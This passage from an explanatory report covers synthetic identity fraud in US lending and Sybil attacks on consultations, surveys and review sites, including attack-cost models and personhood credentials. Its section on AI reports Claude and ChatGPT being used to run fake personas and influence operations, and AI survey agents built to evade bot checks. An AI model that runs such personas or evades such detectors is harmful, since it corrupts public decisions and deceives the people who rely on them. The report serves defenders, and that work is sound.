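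Models trained to detect synthetic borrowers can do much better than older models. A credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine learning tool flagged about 85 percent of synthetic applications in early tests. That percentage excludes any synthetic applications the credit union never recognised, and it doesn't measure how many real applicants the tool flagged.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

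A false positive is a real person wrongly flagged as fake. The Federal Reserve warns that judging applicants by the length of their credit history could shut out immigrants and people who have recently left prison or poverty. Such an applicant may be 40 years old with a six-month credit file because they could not get credit before. Trivial differences in records also cause false positives, such as when a customer signs up as Bob but is listed as Robert. Experts told the Federal Reserve that consumers can find such errors hard to correct.

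The Federal Reserve recommends combining many signals and sources instead of relying on one. This works well when the signals are independent, but several of the common ones are not. For example, a 40-year-old engineer who moved to the United States last year has a short credit file, a Social Security number issued after 2011, no voter registration and no relatives in American records. She may also use a secured card, which requires a deposit. These cards are a common way to start building credit, but the Federal Reserve lists them as another characteristic of synthetic identities. A model that simply adds up these five signals will give her a very high suspicion score, although they all result from her recent arrival.

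A real borrower who is new to the country would benefit more from checks that do not depend on how long she has lived there. Her name, birth date and identity number should match the government's records, and she is unlikely to share a phone or other device with a group of strangers whose credit files began in the same month. These checks can still wrongly flag her if an official has misspelled her name or she lives in crowded shared housing, so a lender also needs to let her submit other documents.

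### Scores that lenders can explain

Equifax (2026) launched a score for synthetic identity fraud in the United States in January 2026, and Equifax Canada (2026) followed in April with a score for how likely an identity is to be real or fabricated. Ordinary credit scores don't reliably detect this fraud, because a carefully cultivated synthetic identity can have an excellent score.

TransUnion released scores for synthetic identities and credit washing on October 20. The scores are meant to help lenders explain refusals as well as detect fraud, according to *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to notify anyone they turn down because of information from a credit bureau. TransUnion called its scores the first of their kind that lenders could use for such decisions, according to Baystreet.ca's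 *TransUnion Climbs on New Product*.

Explaining a refusal gives a real applicant something specific to dispute. If the lender tells the engineer that her credit history is too short, she can offer bank records from the country where she used to live, though the lender still has to be willing to read them. A refusal can be wrong even when it is explained, and the explanation may show a fraudster which part of the identity to improve.

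## What policy changed in the United States and what it achieved

Lenders could not fix every weakness that fraudsters used, even with better software. Only the government could confirm a Social Security number, and only the companies that design credit scores could decide how much a borrowed credit history should count. Officials, Congress and the credit industry tried to fix these weaknesses, but one early change created a new one.

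### Random Social Security numbers

In June 2011 the Social Security Administration (SSA) stopped assigning Social Security numbers by area and sequence and began choosing them at random. The agency wanted the supply of nine-digit numbers to last longer and individual numbers to be harder to guess. Two years earlier, Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon University had shown that they could often predict the first five digits of a younger American's number from the person's date and state of birth.

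The old numbering order had also helped lenders. SSA regularly published the latest blocks of numbers it had issued in each area, so a lender could tell that a number from a later block belonged to nobody. Random assignment made that list useless for new numbers, so a lender could no longer tell whether one belonged to a child, a recent immigrant or no one.

The change therefore made it harder to guess real people's numbers, but also harder to spot invented ones. It may have contributed to the rise after 2011 in new identities that first appeared at a credit bureau. But in those years lending was also moving online and data breaches were exposing more personal details, so the timing alone cannot show how much randomization contributed.

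### Asking SSA whether the details match

Lenders could replace what they had lost with a register check, which means asking the issuer of an identifier whether the submitted details match its records. Katie Wechsler, speaking for a coalition of financial companies, told Congress that SSA had piloted such a service from 2002 and run a permanent one from November 2008 (*Testimony of Katie Wechsler*, 2023). But the number's holder had to sign a paper form, which made the service impractical for lenders that approved credit cards online.

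Section 215 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, a 2018 banking law, required the Social Security Administration (SSA) to accept electronic consent and answer verification requests in real time. The resulting service, eCBSV, opened to a small pilot group in June 2020 and to all eligible financial companies in February 2022.

The applicant first agrees to the check, for example by clicking a button. The lender, or a company working for it, sends SSA the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number. SSA's computers compare the three with its records and return a single "yes" or "no", with a warning if the holder of the number is dead.

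A "yes" means that the name, birth date and Social Security number match a record at SSA. That is enough to expose Shanna Roberts, whose creator had attached a made-up name to a child's number. It does not show that the applicant is the person in the record, because a thief who has bought all three of someone's details will also get a "yes". SSA forbids companies to advertise the service as identity verification.

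The check therefore makes fake borrowers harder to create. A fraudster who could otherwise invent as many people as they like needs the matching details of a different real person for each identity, and those people may eventually notice and complain. A match can also help honest applicants with short credit files, such as the engineer who has just moved to the country. Wechsler said that lenders were increasingly using eCBSV to accept people like her.

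A "no" is harder to interpret. Wechsler reported that about eight checks in 100 failed, and cited an analysis by SentiLink, which sells access to the service, that attributed three of the eight to fraud. The other five generally came from real customers who had mistyped something or used a nickname. A lender that refused everyone who failed would turn away about five real customers for every three frauds it stopped.

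Errors in the register can add to these mistakes. A wrong name, birth date or death entry can make an honest applicant fail, and the applicant may not know the record is wrong. In October 2026, SSA announced the largest clean-up of Social Security number records in its history, according to FOX Business' *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026).

### The 2024 audit

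GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) found that far fewer companies used eCBSV than SSA had expected. SSA had projected 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks for fiscal year 2021. Through fiscal 2023 the service had 25 direct users, who made 76.8 million checks a year. Intermediaries such as credit bureaus made about 87 percent of those checks, on behalf of some 946 financial institutions.

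SSA's projection was a poor benchmark. Wechsler's coalition and two other industry groups said they had told the agency in 2019 to expect 300 to 400 million checks a year, and fewer if lenders could reuse results. Actual use was only about a fifth to a quarter of even that estimate.

The shortfall mattered because the 2018 law required users to pay the whole cost. By the end of fiscal 2023 SSA had spent about $62 million and recovered about $25 million. It had responded to low participation by raising prices. A company making 200,000 checks a year paid $14,300 under the first annual schedule, $40,000 from 2022 and $130,000 from July 2023.

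GAO interviewed 16 industry participants, including five that did not use the service. It chose them to represent different kinds of company, so their answers do not measure opinion across the industry. All but one described problems with fees. Ten said the price structure gave them no reason to make more checks, because users had to buy a year's allowance of checks in advance and move to a much larger one if they ran out. Several had restricted the checks to riskier customers or products to save money.

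One participant told GAO that alternatives such as credit reports cost about half as much. But credit reports are a weaker check because they can repeat details that the fraudster supplied, as in Shanna's case.

Ten of the 16 also complained about the bare yes-or-no answer, and eight about the consent rules. The applicant's consent has to name the financial institution that will receive the result. That is awkward for car loans, where a buyer often applies at the dealership before anyone knows which lender will make the loan. This is a serious problem because car loans accounted for $1.5 billion of US lenders' $2.4 billion exposure to synthetic identities in June 2026, according to TransUnion estimates reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure*.

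SSA had no performance goals for the use of eCBSV. Officials told GAO that their main aim was to recover the development costs, and that they did not regard the service as part of the agency's mission. This is understandable, since SSA exists to pay benefits and gains little when a bank avoids a bad loan. But this left nobody at the agency responsible for finding out whether the service reduced fraud, the law's stated purpose.

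### Why SSA resisted detailed answers, then gave them

Lenders wanted to know which detail had failed to match. SSA officials replied that telling them could help fraudsters. SSA's matching software allows for common typing errors, and someone who learned how it did so might get a match with inaccurate details. Officials also worried about disclosing personal information, because SSA does not collect the consent itself or confirm that the person giving it holds the Social Security number.

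Identifying which field is wrong makes guessing much easier. Suppose a fraudster has a real number and needs the right name from 1,000 possibilities and the right birth date from 365. If the answer is only "yes" or "no" to the whole set, there are 365,000 combinations to try. If the answer identifies the wrong field, the fraudster can test a name and a date at the same time and find both within 1,000 attempts. Lenders should notice either pattern, but 1,000 attempts are much easier to spread among different companies.

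In March 2025 SSA reversed its position, citing GAO's audit and requests from users in *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025). From May 31, a "no" response indicated which detail did not match. Under the safeguards in SSA's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*, lenders must not tell the applicant which field failed, and applicants must consent to the fuller disclosure.

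This compromise gives honest customers some protection from a misspelling, since a lender can treat a name that doesn't match differently from a number that belongs to someone else. Kratovil (2025), in *eCBSV is Giving Us More Data*, made the same argument for SentiLink. But the secrecy rule may be hard to keep in practice, because if a lender asks an applicant to check only the birth date, the applicant can guess what went wrong.

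SSA also lowered its prices twice in 2025. Its *Notice of Tier Subscription Expansion and Fee Decrease* (2025) announced the first cut in January, and a second took effect on April 7. A company making 200,000 checks now pays $98,000 a year, a quarter less than in 2023 but almost seven times the original price. Fees range from $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million, according to SSA's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*.

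Some in the industry had predicted a "death spiral", in which higher fees would drive users away and force SSA to raise fees again, according to Biometric Update's *The Trump administration says it has a plan to expand eCBSV access*. That had not happened by the end of fiscal 2024. SSA collected $16.1 million that year, up from $9.5 million the year before, and expected to recover all its costs by fiscal 2027. The service had become financially safer but had not reached many more applicants, and SSA's forecast of 58 million checks a year was below the number GAO had counted for 2023.

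By December 2025 SSA had also adopted performance goals, which GAO accepted as meeting its recommendation. They include measures such as system uptime, response times, costs and the number of checks, but no measure of fraud. SSA planned to admit users outside finance by June 2026. In September, its website still limited the service to financial institutions and companies working for them, so an agency running a public consultation could not use it to check commenters.

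### Limits on borrowed credit histories

Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO credit score, announced in 2007 that its next formula would ignore authorized-user accounts. Fraudsters could still have paid strangers to add them to a card, but this would no longer have improved their scores.

The plan conflicted with a fair-lending rule. Lenders had often reported a couple's accounts only in the husband's name, so a divorced or widowed woman could have no credit history. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that consider credit history to count accounts shared by spouses, including those on which one spouse is an authorized user. Credit files did not mark which authorized users were spouses, so Fair Isaac could not exclude strangers' authorized-user accounts without also excluding those of spouses.

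Fair Isaac reversed its decision in 2008 after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It kept authorized-user accounts and said the new formula would reduce the benefit of rented ones. It did not publish its method, which made the method harder for fraudsters to evade and for outsiders to judge.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner found that the largest gains from piggybacking went to people with few accounts or short histories, which is the kind of file a newly invented borrower has. Lenders could mark which authorized users are spouses so that a score could ignore the rest. But this would take away the credit histories of many young adults whose parents had added them to a card.

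The FTC has acted against companies that sell places on other people's credit card accounts. In 2020 it brought and settled a case against BoostMyScore, which it accused of exaggerating how much customers' credit scores would rise and of illegally charging them in advance. The case protected people who bought the service, but fraudsters could still benefit from being added to other people's accounts and could recruit cardholders through private advertisements, as the New Jersey ring had done.

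A Federal Reserve paper in 2019, more than a decade after Fair Isaac's compromise, cited ID Analytics' estimate that nearly half of synthetic identities used piggybacking. Without a comparable figure from before 2008, it is impossible to tell whether the new formula reduced piggybacking, but it clearly did not end it.

### A common definition and shared warnings

Lenders also disagreed about what to count as synthetic identity fraud. In 2021 the Federal Reserve, working with industry specialists, defined it as using a combination of personal details "to fabricate a person or entity" for a dishonest purpose and for personal or financial gain. It hoped lenders would label cases the same way, so that they could compare losses and train detection models on each other's cases.

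The definition covers more than bust-outs. Wechsler's testimony lists three common uses of synthetic identities. In a payment default scheme, the fraudster never intends to repay. In credit repair, someone hides a bad credit record behind a new identity. In "fraud for living", someone uses false details to get a job, a home or a bank account.

Synthetic identity fraud, unlike a Sybil attack, doesn't always make one person count as several. A man who rents one apartment under an invented name has deceived the landlord, but he is still one tenant. He becomes a Sybil attacker only if he uses extra names to be counted more than once. A statistic that follows the Federal Reserve's definition of synthetic identity fraud can therefore include people who have not been counted more than once, and some who always pay their bills.

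The Federal Reserve could not require anyone to adopt its wording. In its 2024 audit, GAO still described synthetic identity fraud as combining real and fake information, which seems to leave out an identity with no real details.

A shared label is more useful if lenders can also share their cases. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects participating financial institutions from liability when they exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. In December 2020 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) clarified that this can include information about suspected fraud, since fraud produces money that criminals then launder. This addressed one of the banks' legal concerns, but sharing remained voluntary, and a bank that writes off a fake borrower as a bad debt has not identified any suspected fraud to share.

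### The right to dispute a debt

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit files, and the credit bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days. Congress added a faster remedy for identity-theft victims in 2003. If they supply an official identity-theft report and proof of identity, the bureau generally has to block the fraudulent debts from their files within four business days.

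Real victims need this speed because a false debt can keep them from getting a mortgage or an apartment. But the short deadline also helps people who practise credit washing, since their false claims can look much like those of real victims.

The law lets bureaus refuse or reverse a block if the claim contains a material misrepresentation, but they have to discover it first. TransUnion found that borrowers often defaulted soon after such removals, which suggests that many false claims succeed. The company's new credit-washing score warns lenders after a debt has been removed from a credit report, but doesn't prevent the removal.

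People make similar false claims directly to their banks. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), these claims accounted for 4.5 percent of fraud dollars, about twice the share a year earlier. PYMNTS adds that a bank can catch a false dispute and still lose the money.

Congress has continued to strengthen help for real victims. A law signed on October 7, 2026 directs SSA to give anyone whose Social Security number has been compromised a single point of contact, according to FedScoop's *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law* (2026). A child who found Shanna Roberts's debts attached to his number would have one office to deal with at SSA, but he would still have to persuade the credit bureaus and lenders that the debts were not his.

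### Did fraud fall?

Published loss figures differ too much to show directly what the policy achieved. GAO's audit cites two loss estimates publicised by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, along with FinCEN's total from banks' official reports. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives a more recent estimate from Mitek, an identity-verification company, and the research firm Datos Insights.

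| Amount | Period | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 2016 | Estimated losses from synthetic identity fraud, including fraud that lenders may have recorded as bad debt | GAO |
| $20 billion | 2020 | A later estimate of total losses, from a different study | GAO |
| $182 million | 2021 | Suspicious activity in about 3,000 reports that financial institutions filed and linked to synthetic identities | GAO |
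| $2.94 billion | 2025 | Estimated US losses on unsecured credit, which excludes car loans and mortgages | Biometric Update |
| $2.4 billion | End of June 2026 | Money that US lenders could lose on open accounts, including car loans | Pogorelec |

The rows in the table can't safely be read as a trend, because the studies measured different things. Comparing the first two rows would suggest that losses more than tripled in four years, and comparing the second with the fourth would suggest that they then fell by 85 percent. Mitek and Datos put unsecured credit losses in 2020 at $1.8 billion, so two estimates for the same year differ by a factor of 11. Some of the gap must come from the kinds of losses each includes, and some probably comes from how each firm guesses at fraud that lenders never identified.

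The $182 million is the closest to a direct count, but it covers only cases that a bank recognised as synthetic and reported, so GAO considered it a likely underestimate. The figure also measures suspicious activity, which may not have ended in a loss. A rise in it could come from better detection or more diligent reporting as easily as from more fraud.

TransUnion's $2.4 billion figure measures the money at risk at one point in time. It would fall if lenders closed suspicious accounts, but also if fraudsters carried out their bust-outs and turned the exposure into losses, so a lower figure would not necessarily mean an improvement.

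Some reports count the wider cost of fraud, such as investigations and staff time, as well as the stolen money. Randall (2026), in *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*, reports that fraud of all kinds costs US financial firms $5.47 for every dollar lost, up from $4.00. A "cost" estimate could therefore be more than five times a "loss" estimate for the same crimes.

Comparing figures from a single source avoids some of these problems. Mitek and Datos put unsecured losses at $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025, an increase of about 10 percent a year. They also give a baseline growth rate of roughly 16 percent, at which losses would have reached almost $3.8 billion by 2025, so the two claims must be based on different assumptions or periods. Both imply that losses grew during the first five years of eCBSV.

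SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) gives more encouraging figures. It reports that the rate of synthetic fraud fell during the first half of 2026 and was lower than a year earlier, though it stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 percent of applications, as in all the company's previous reports. SentiLink sells fraud detection, so it had no obvious commercial reason to report a fall. But its customers already pay for protection, and fraudsters may have moved on to other companies.

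LexisNexis, by contrast, found that the frequency of synthetic identity fraud rose eightfold in 2025 and reached 11 percent of all reported fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025*. Its data covered 116 billion online transactions worldwide, including retail, media and gambling as well as finance. The rise was particularly strong in Latin America, where regulated gambling was growing.

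Both findings can be true. SentiLink measured applications to open accounts in the United States, while LexisNexis measured reported fraud across many industries and countries, and in an earlier period. The eightfold rise to 11 percent also started from a very low base, about 1.4 percent if total fraud stayed constant. Some of the increase could come from companies starting to recognise and label a fraud they used to miss. LexisNexis's result is good evidence that the problem is spreading, but we can learn little from it about whether American banking policy worked.

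Another possibility is that fraudsters have changed methods. The rate of ordinary identity theft that SentiLink reported for the first half of 2026 was higher than in any of its earlier reports, although it was falling. Register checks could be pushing criminals away from invented people and toward complete stolen identities, which pass the checks. Stolen data could also have become cheaper or easier to use, and SentiLink points to better tools for disguising where an application comes from.

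Neither these figures nor GAO's audit, which examined eCBSV's costs and use, isolates the service's effect. Kratovil calls eCBSV "very effective" but does not estimate how much fraud it has prevented. Wechsler, another strong supporter, told Congress that the service's yes-or-no answers made its effect very difficult to determine.

A researcher could compare lenders that joined in 2020 with similar lenders that joined later or not at all. The comparison would need to account for differences between them, because early users may have had worse fraud problems or already taken more care. It would also need a reliable count of fake borrowers in both groups, since a lender that starts checking numbers will recognise more of them and may appear to have more fraud. A cleaner test would be for one lender to check a random half of its applicants and compare later losses between the halves.

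The 2025 changes made such a study more feasible, because lenders can now distinguish a misspelled name from a number that belongs to someone else. But the study is also less likely to appear, because SSA, citing the increased risk of disclosure, now forbids lenders to publish any analysis or research on the results. SSA could still publish national totals itself, or let an independent researcher do so without revealing how the matching works.

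## Which lessons carry over from credit, and what a fake person costs

Consultations, surveys and review sites have no credit bureaus, but they share some of the weaknesses that cost American lenders so much money. Each row below lists a weakness in the credit system, its counterpart in these systems, and a control that follows from it.

| Weakness in credit | Counterpart elsewhere | Control |
|---|---|---|
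| A refused application created a credit file, which the next lender took as a sign that the applicant existed | A sign-up creates a profile with a name, a picture and a joining date | Record what somebody actually checked about each account, and give the mere existence of a profile no weight |
| Cardholders sold authorized-user slots, and their payment history came with them | Owners sell or rent out accounts, along with their followers, ratings and past posts | Check the holder again when an account suddenly changes device, country or subject |
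| Fraudsters kept sleeper borrowers until an opportunity arose | Attackers buy or keep aged accounts until they need them | Don't accept age alone as evidence, and look for old accounts that become active together |
| Lenders recorded fake borrowers' defaults as bad debts, so their models learned nothing | Fake opinions stay in the total, and nobody labels them | Investigate a random sample of accepted entries, label the fakes and search for linked accounts |

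Buying a social media account doesn't require criminal contacts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found over 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on a single marketplace, Fameswap, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. Actual sales may total far less. The 1,590 sales that disclosed a price came to $1.16 million, or about $730 each, though many deals are private.

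Selling an account often leaves traces, because the buyer logs in from a new place and posts about new things. A real person who moves abroad and buys a phone leaves some of the same traces, so the operator should ask for evidence before closing the account. Renting one out is harder to spot if the owner keeps the device and posts whatever the customer wants.

### Where the comparison with lending fails

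Unlike banks, most websites have no legal duty to identify their users, and few have tried to. The online-abuse researcher Renée DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, notes that platforms usually wanted one account per person, while only high-stakes services such as online banks tied accounts to named people. Agencies built public comment systems to hear from citizens, not to check who they were.

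A lender can also check an applicant's details with the Social Security Administration through eCBSV, which agencies running consultations cannot use. A review site with users in fifty countries would need a similar service in each country, and some users would not be in any of the registers.

A fake borrower eventually stops paying. Many lenders mistook the default for ordinary bad luck, but they had a date, an amount and an account to investigate. When some of the respondents to a consultation are fake, no similar event exposes them after the agency publishes its totals.

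Lenders also extend trust gradually. Shanna Roberts's creator needed four years to earn high credit limits. But a consultation usually gives a newcomer's response full weight on the day it arrives, so an attacker can skip the cultivation stage.

Finally, a lender needs to know whom to pursue for a debt, but a consultation or review site may have good reason not to know its participants' names. An employee who reviews a bad employer could lose their job if identified. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept that real-name rules may deter bots but warn that they endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They also note that millions of people online lack identification and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. An operator who copied lenders' identity checks could therefore lose the participants with the most useful information and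 still admit some fakes.

### When an attack pays

Without a register or a default to rely on, an operator can still ask whether an attack would be worth the money. A Sybil attack pays when

V(N) > F + cN

where V(N) is what the attacker gains from N accepted identities, F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack, and c is the cost of one more accepted identity. Margolin and Levine (2008), in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, proposed a similar test. They compared the value of the attacker's goal with the cost of identities, and calculated a critical ratio for each application above which an attack becomes worthwhile. Their analysis showed that a successful attack can be expensive even where nobody can prevent it.

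An attacker who spends $2,000 on software and $3 on each of 10,000 identities would lose money on a review site that gives each new member a $1 voucher, because the attack costs $32,000 and brings in $10,000. But the same identities would be cheap for a company that expected to gain $500,000 from a favorable consultation result. A $3 charge would hardly have deterred the New Jersey ring, whose fake borrowers cost lenders about $29,000 each.

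The attacker can also reuse the identities. If all 10,000 work on five sites, the $30,000 spent on them comes to $0.60 per use. If all five sites offered the same voucher and none added a further cost for the attacker, they would pay out $50,000 and the attacker would make a profit of $18,000. A manager who counted only one site's vouchers would have calculated that the attacker loses $22,000.

Sellers of fake accounts already work this way. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before opening an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* described an index of the codes' prices. Anton Dek, one of the index's creators, explained that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook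 and Telegram, then profit from the other platforms.

Over the year to July 2025, the average code cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. But the test depends on the cost per *accepted* identity, and not every code works. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of codes from one large vendor worked, compared with over 90 percent from another. At the average US price, and without refunds, an accepted account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and under $0.30 from the second.

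The number of identities an attacker needs depends on the goal. In a consultation with 3,000 honest responses, 1,000 fakes would make up a quarter of the total and 3,001 would be a majority. If a phone number were the only obstacle and every code worked, that majority would cost about $780.

In other systems, each extra identity earns less than the one before. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which participants share a reward in proportion to their identities. If the reward is $10, each identity costs $0.10, and others already hold three identities, someone who joins once nets $2.40 and someone who joins twice nets $3.80. An attacker does best with 14 identities, which collect 82 percent of the reward. To make even a second identity unprofitable, the operator would have to raise the cost of each identity above $1.50, which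 would leave an honest participant with less than $1.

These sums are only as accurate as the estimate of c, which operators often have to guess. *The Price of Forgery*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, would estimate c by paying people to declare their own identities fake. The lowest payment that gets forgers to come forward would show what a forgery costs. A dollar figure would let operators compare a passport scan with a vouching scheme, but the method depends on forgers preferring the payment to whatever else they could do with the identities.

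### Identities that share a cost

An operator can know the price of a phone number and still overestimate the cost of an attack, because several accounts may use the same number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) names this problem and analyzes it mathematically. Identity amortization occurs when sharing a resource makes the minimum cost of a set of identities lower than it would be if each had its own.

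In the basic model, each unit of the resource costs K and supports up to m identities. Each identity also has a cost c that it cannot share, such as the price of an email account. Without sharing, g identities cost g(K + c). With sharing, they cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where ⌈g/m⌉, the number of units needed, is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

Real attackers can choose among several resources, so the main result covers a whole list of resources and their prices. For a large enough attack, sharing resources among identities saves money exactly when at least one resource, used to full capacity, costs less per identity than the cheapest way to get a single identity. A defender needs only the prices and capacities to check this.

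Maleki and colleagues apply the test to prices for phone-verified Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A single code cost $0.14 and verified one account. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and they assume it could verify five. At the highest price, a card cost as much as three codes, so sharing it saved money from the fourth account on. Including email and CAPTCHAs, 60 accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes, $5.38 with 12 shared SIM cards at the highest price, and $2.02 with 12 at the lowest. A defender who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

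The same figures show how an operator can pick the wrong remedy. With SIM cards at $0.42, raising the price of a code by a cent would cost the attacker nothing, because the attacker buys cards instead, but an honest person who needs one code would pay more. Limiting each number to three accounts would raise the attacker's bill back to $8.74 without charging that person anything. The limit would inconvenience a large family that shares a phone, but the model doesn't include this.

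In 2023, the Tor network raised its limit from two relays per internet address to eight. In Maleki and colleagues' model, this made it 8 to 72 percent cheaper to run a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden websites. The saving is largest when addresses are expensive compared with running a relay. They calculated these costs from the measured size of the network, and do not claim that anyone took advantage of the change.

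Their model covers identities that share a resource within one system at one time. They leave to future research the reuse of a resource across services, as in the $0.60 example. Such reuse could make the overestimate much larger, since a SIM card that verifies five accounts on one platform may verify five more on the next.

### What AI does to the cost

After getting an account, an attacker has to make it look like a person, which used to take human labor. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's human-run 2016 Twitter campaign. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

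They expect AI swarms to overcome some of the limits on such operations. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for activity too similar to be independent, so varied text, realistic pictures and irregular posting times make a swarm harder to find. The agents can also stay active around the clock for months. Much of this was a forecast, but later measurements support parts of it.

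*MetaPersona* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, puts the cost of writing 1,000 backstories with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about $8.52, or less than a cent each. The average US phone verification costs about 30 times as much.

AI can also do the daily upkeep of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 social media accounts for paying clients. Claude kept each persona consistent and decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, although nothing they posted went viral.

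OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, likely based in China, who used ChatGPT to edit work reports about building credible "daily life" personas and keeping backup accounts. Most of their posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two more campaigns, which used fake journalists and a fake think tank much as the New Jersey ring used sham companies.

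Other campaigns have found an audience. *Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026) identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts whose 3,201 videos about the US–Canada trade war had drawn 22.1 million views since August. The network used real influencers' faces with AI voices and redrawn lips. Views do not show that anybody changed their mind, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

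That uncertainty offers little comfort to someone who runs a consultation, because a fake response, unlike a social media persona, doesn't need readers to have influence. It counts as soon as the system accepts it.

Whether a fake survey respondent is worth its cost depends on the attacker's motive. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, had an expert who knew all their tests build an agent to evade them. The finished agent was never caught, but it spent $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1 and took almost three times as long as a person would.

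That agent would lose money, but someone who wanted to distort the results could use it to get 200 responses for about $1,050 after collecting the payments, plus the cost of 200 accounts on the survey platform. Running costs may fall. But every agent whose designers did not know the tests failed them. Learning the tests is part of the fixed cost F, and a researcher who keeps changing them makes the attacker pay that part again.

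AI does much less to reduce the cost of a distinct body. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI could not convincingly pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. The first claim is sturdier, because software cannot appear at an office as a thousand different people, while new mathematics could undermine the second. But an attacker can pay real people to go, at whatever price they will accept, and DiResta describes AI agents that already hire humans for errands through a service called RentAHuman.

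AI also cannot write an invented person into an official register just by producing convincing papers. The attacker has to corrupt the register, deceive its staff or use a real person's details. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, which suggests that such requirements raise an attacker's costs. But an operator who accepts phone numbers from anywhere gets only the protection that the cheapest country provides. For example, a fake Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on an American election, and few readers will notice where it was registered.

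Requiring accounts to be old is only a partial defense, as it was against fake borrowers. AI makes it cheap to maintain a fake account for a year, but the attacker still has to wait out that year or buy an aged account.

### What an operator can change

An operator can make identities more expensive, make them less rewarding, or stop basing influence on how many identities someone controls. Schroeder and colleagues argue that technical defenses should aim to raise attackers' costs and risk of discovery, since foolproof prevention is unrealistic.

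An added burden on creating identities works best when it applies to each identity separately and AI cannot reduce it. A fee meets both conditions, but honest people have to pay it too, and Adler and colleagues point out that payments weigh most heavily on people with low incomes. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) notes that when a system charges for social connections, a price most people can afford is a modest business expense for a wealthy attacker. A $3 fee might keep a poor tenant out of a housing consultation without deterring a developer who has millions at stake.

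Lowering the reward can be cheaper for everyone. If the five review sites halved their vouchers to 50 cents, the attacker would spend $32,000 to collect $25,000. Sites can also hold back a reward until a member has bought something, or give new accounts little weight in ratings, much as lenders start customers on low credit limits. Patient attackers may wait, as the creators of sleeper borrowers did, but they have to maintain their accounts in the meantime. A consultation has less room to lower the reward, because the attacker wants the decision itself.

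The remaining option is to make V(N) stop growing with N. An agency does this when it weighs distinct arguments instead of counting comments. AI can produce a thousand different arguments, so the agency may still have a lot to read, but it no longer has to decide how many of the writers exist. An opinion survey has to count people because it estimates how many hold a view, but its operator can choose whom to invite, so an attacker cannot add respondents simply by inventing them.

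## Asking for proof that a participant is one real person

Some operators have to count people without choosing whom to invite, such as a town that lets any resident vote online about its library's opening hours. The town could ask for names and identity documents, but some residents would then not vote, and the town would have a record of how each person voted.

A personhood credential is meant to replace a person's name and identity document. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person only one credential. They also require that nobody can link a person's uses of the credential at different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records, which distinguishes it from a digital identity card.

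### How a credential stops a second vote

The method borrows from digital cash, whose designers had to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Suppose Maya wants to take part in the library vote twice.

1. Maya's phone generates a long random secret and computes a public key from it. Anyone may see the key, but nobody can work backwards from it to the secret.
2. Maya shows an issuer her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has used this passport to enroll before, marks it as used, and adds her key to a list of valid keys. (In other designs the issuer signs something for her phone to keep.) It doesn't have to record which key goes with which passport.
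3. To vote, her phone combines the secret with the name of the vote and computes a pseudonym, say 7F3A. Cryptographers call this a nullifier.
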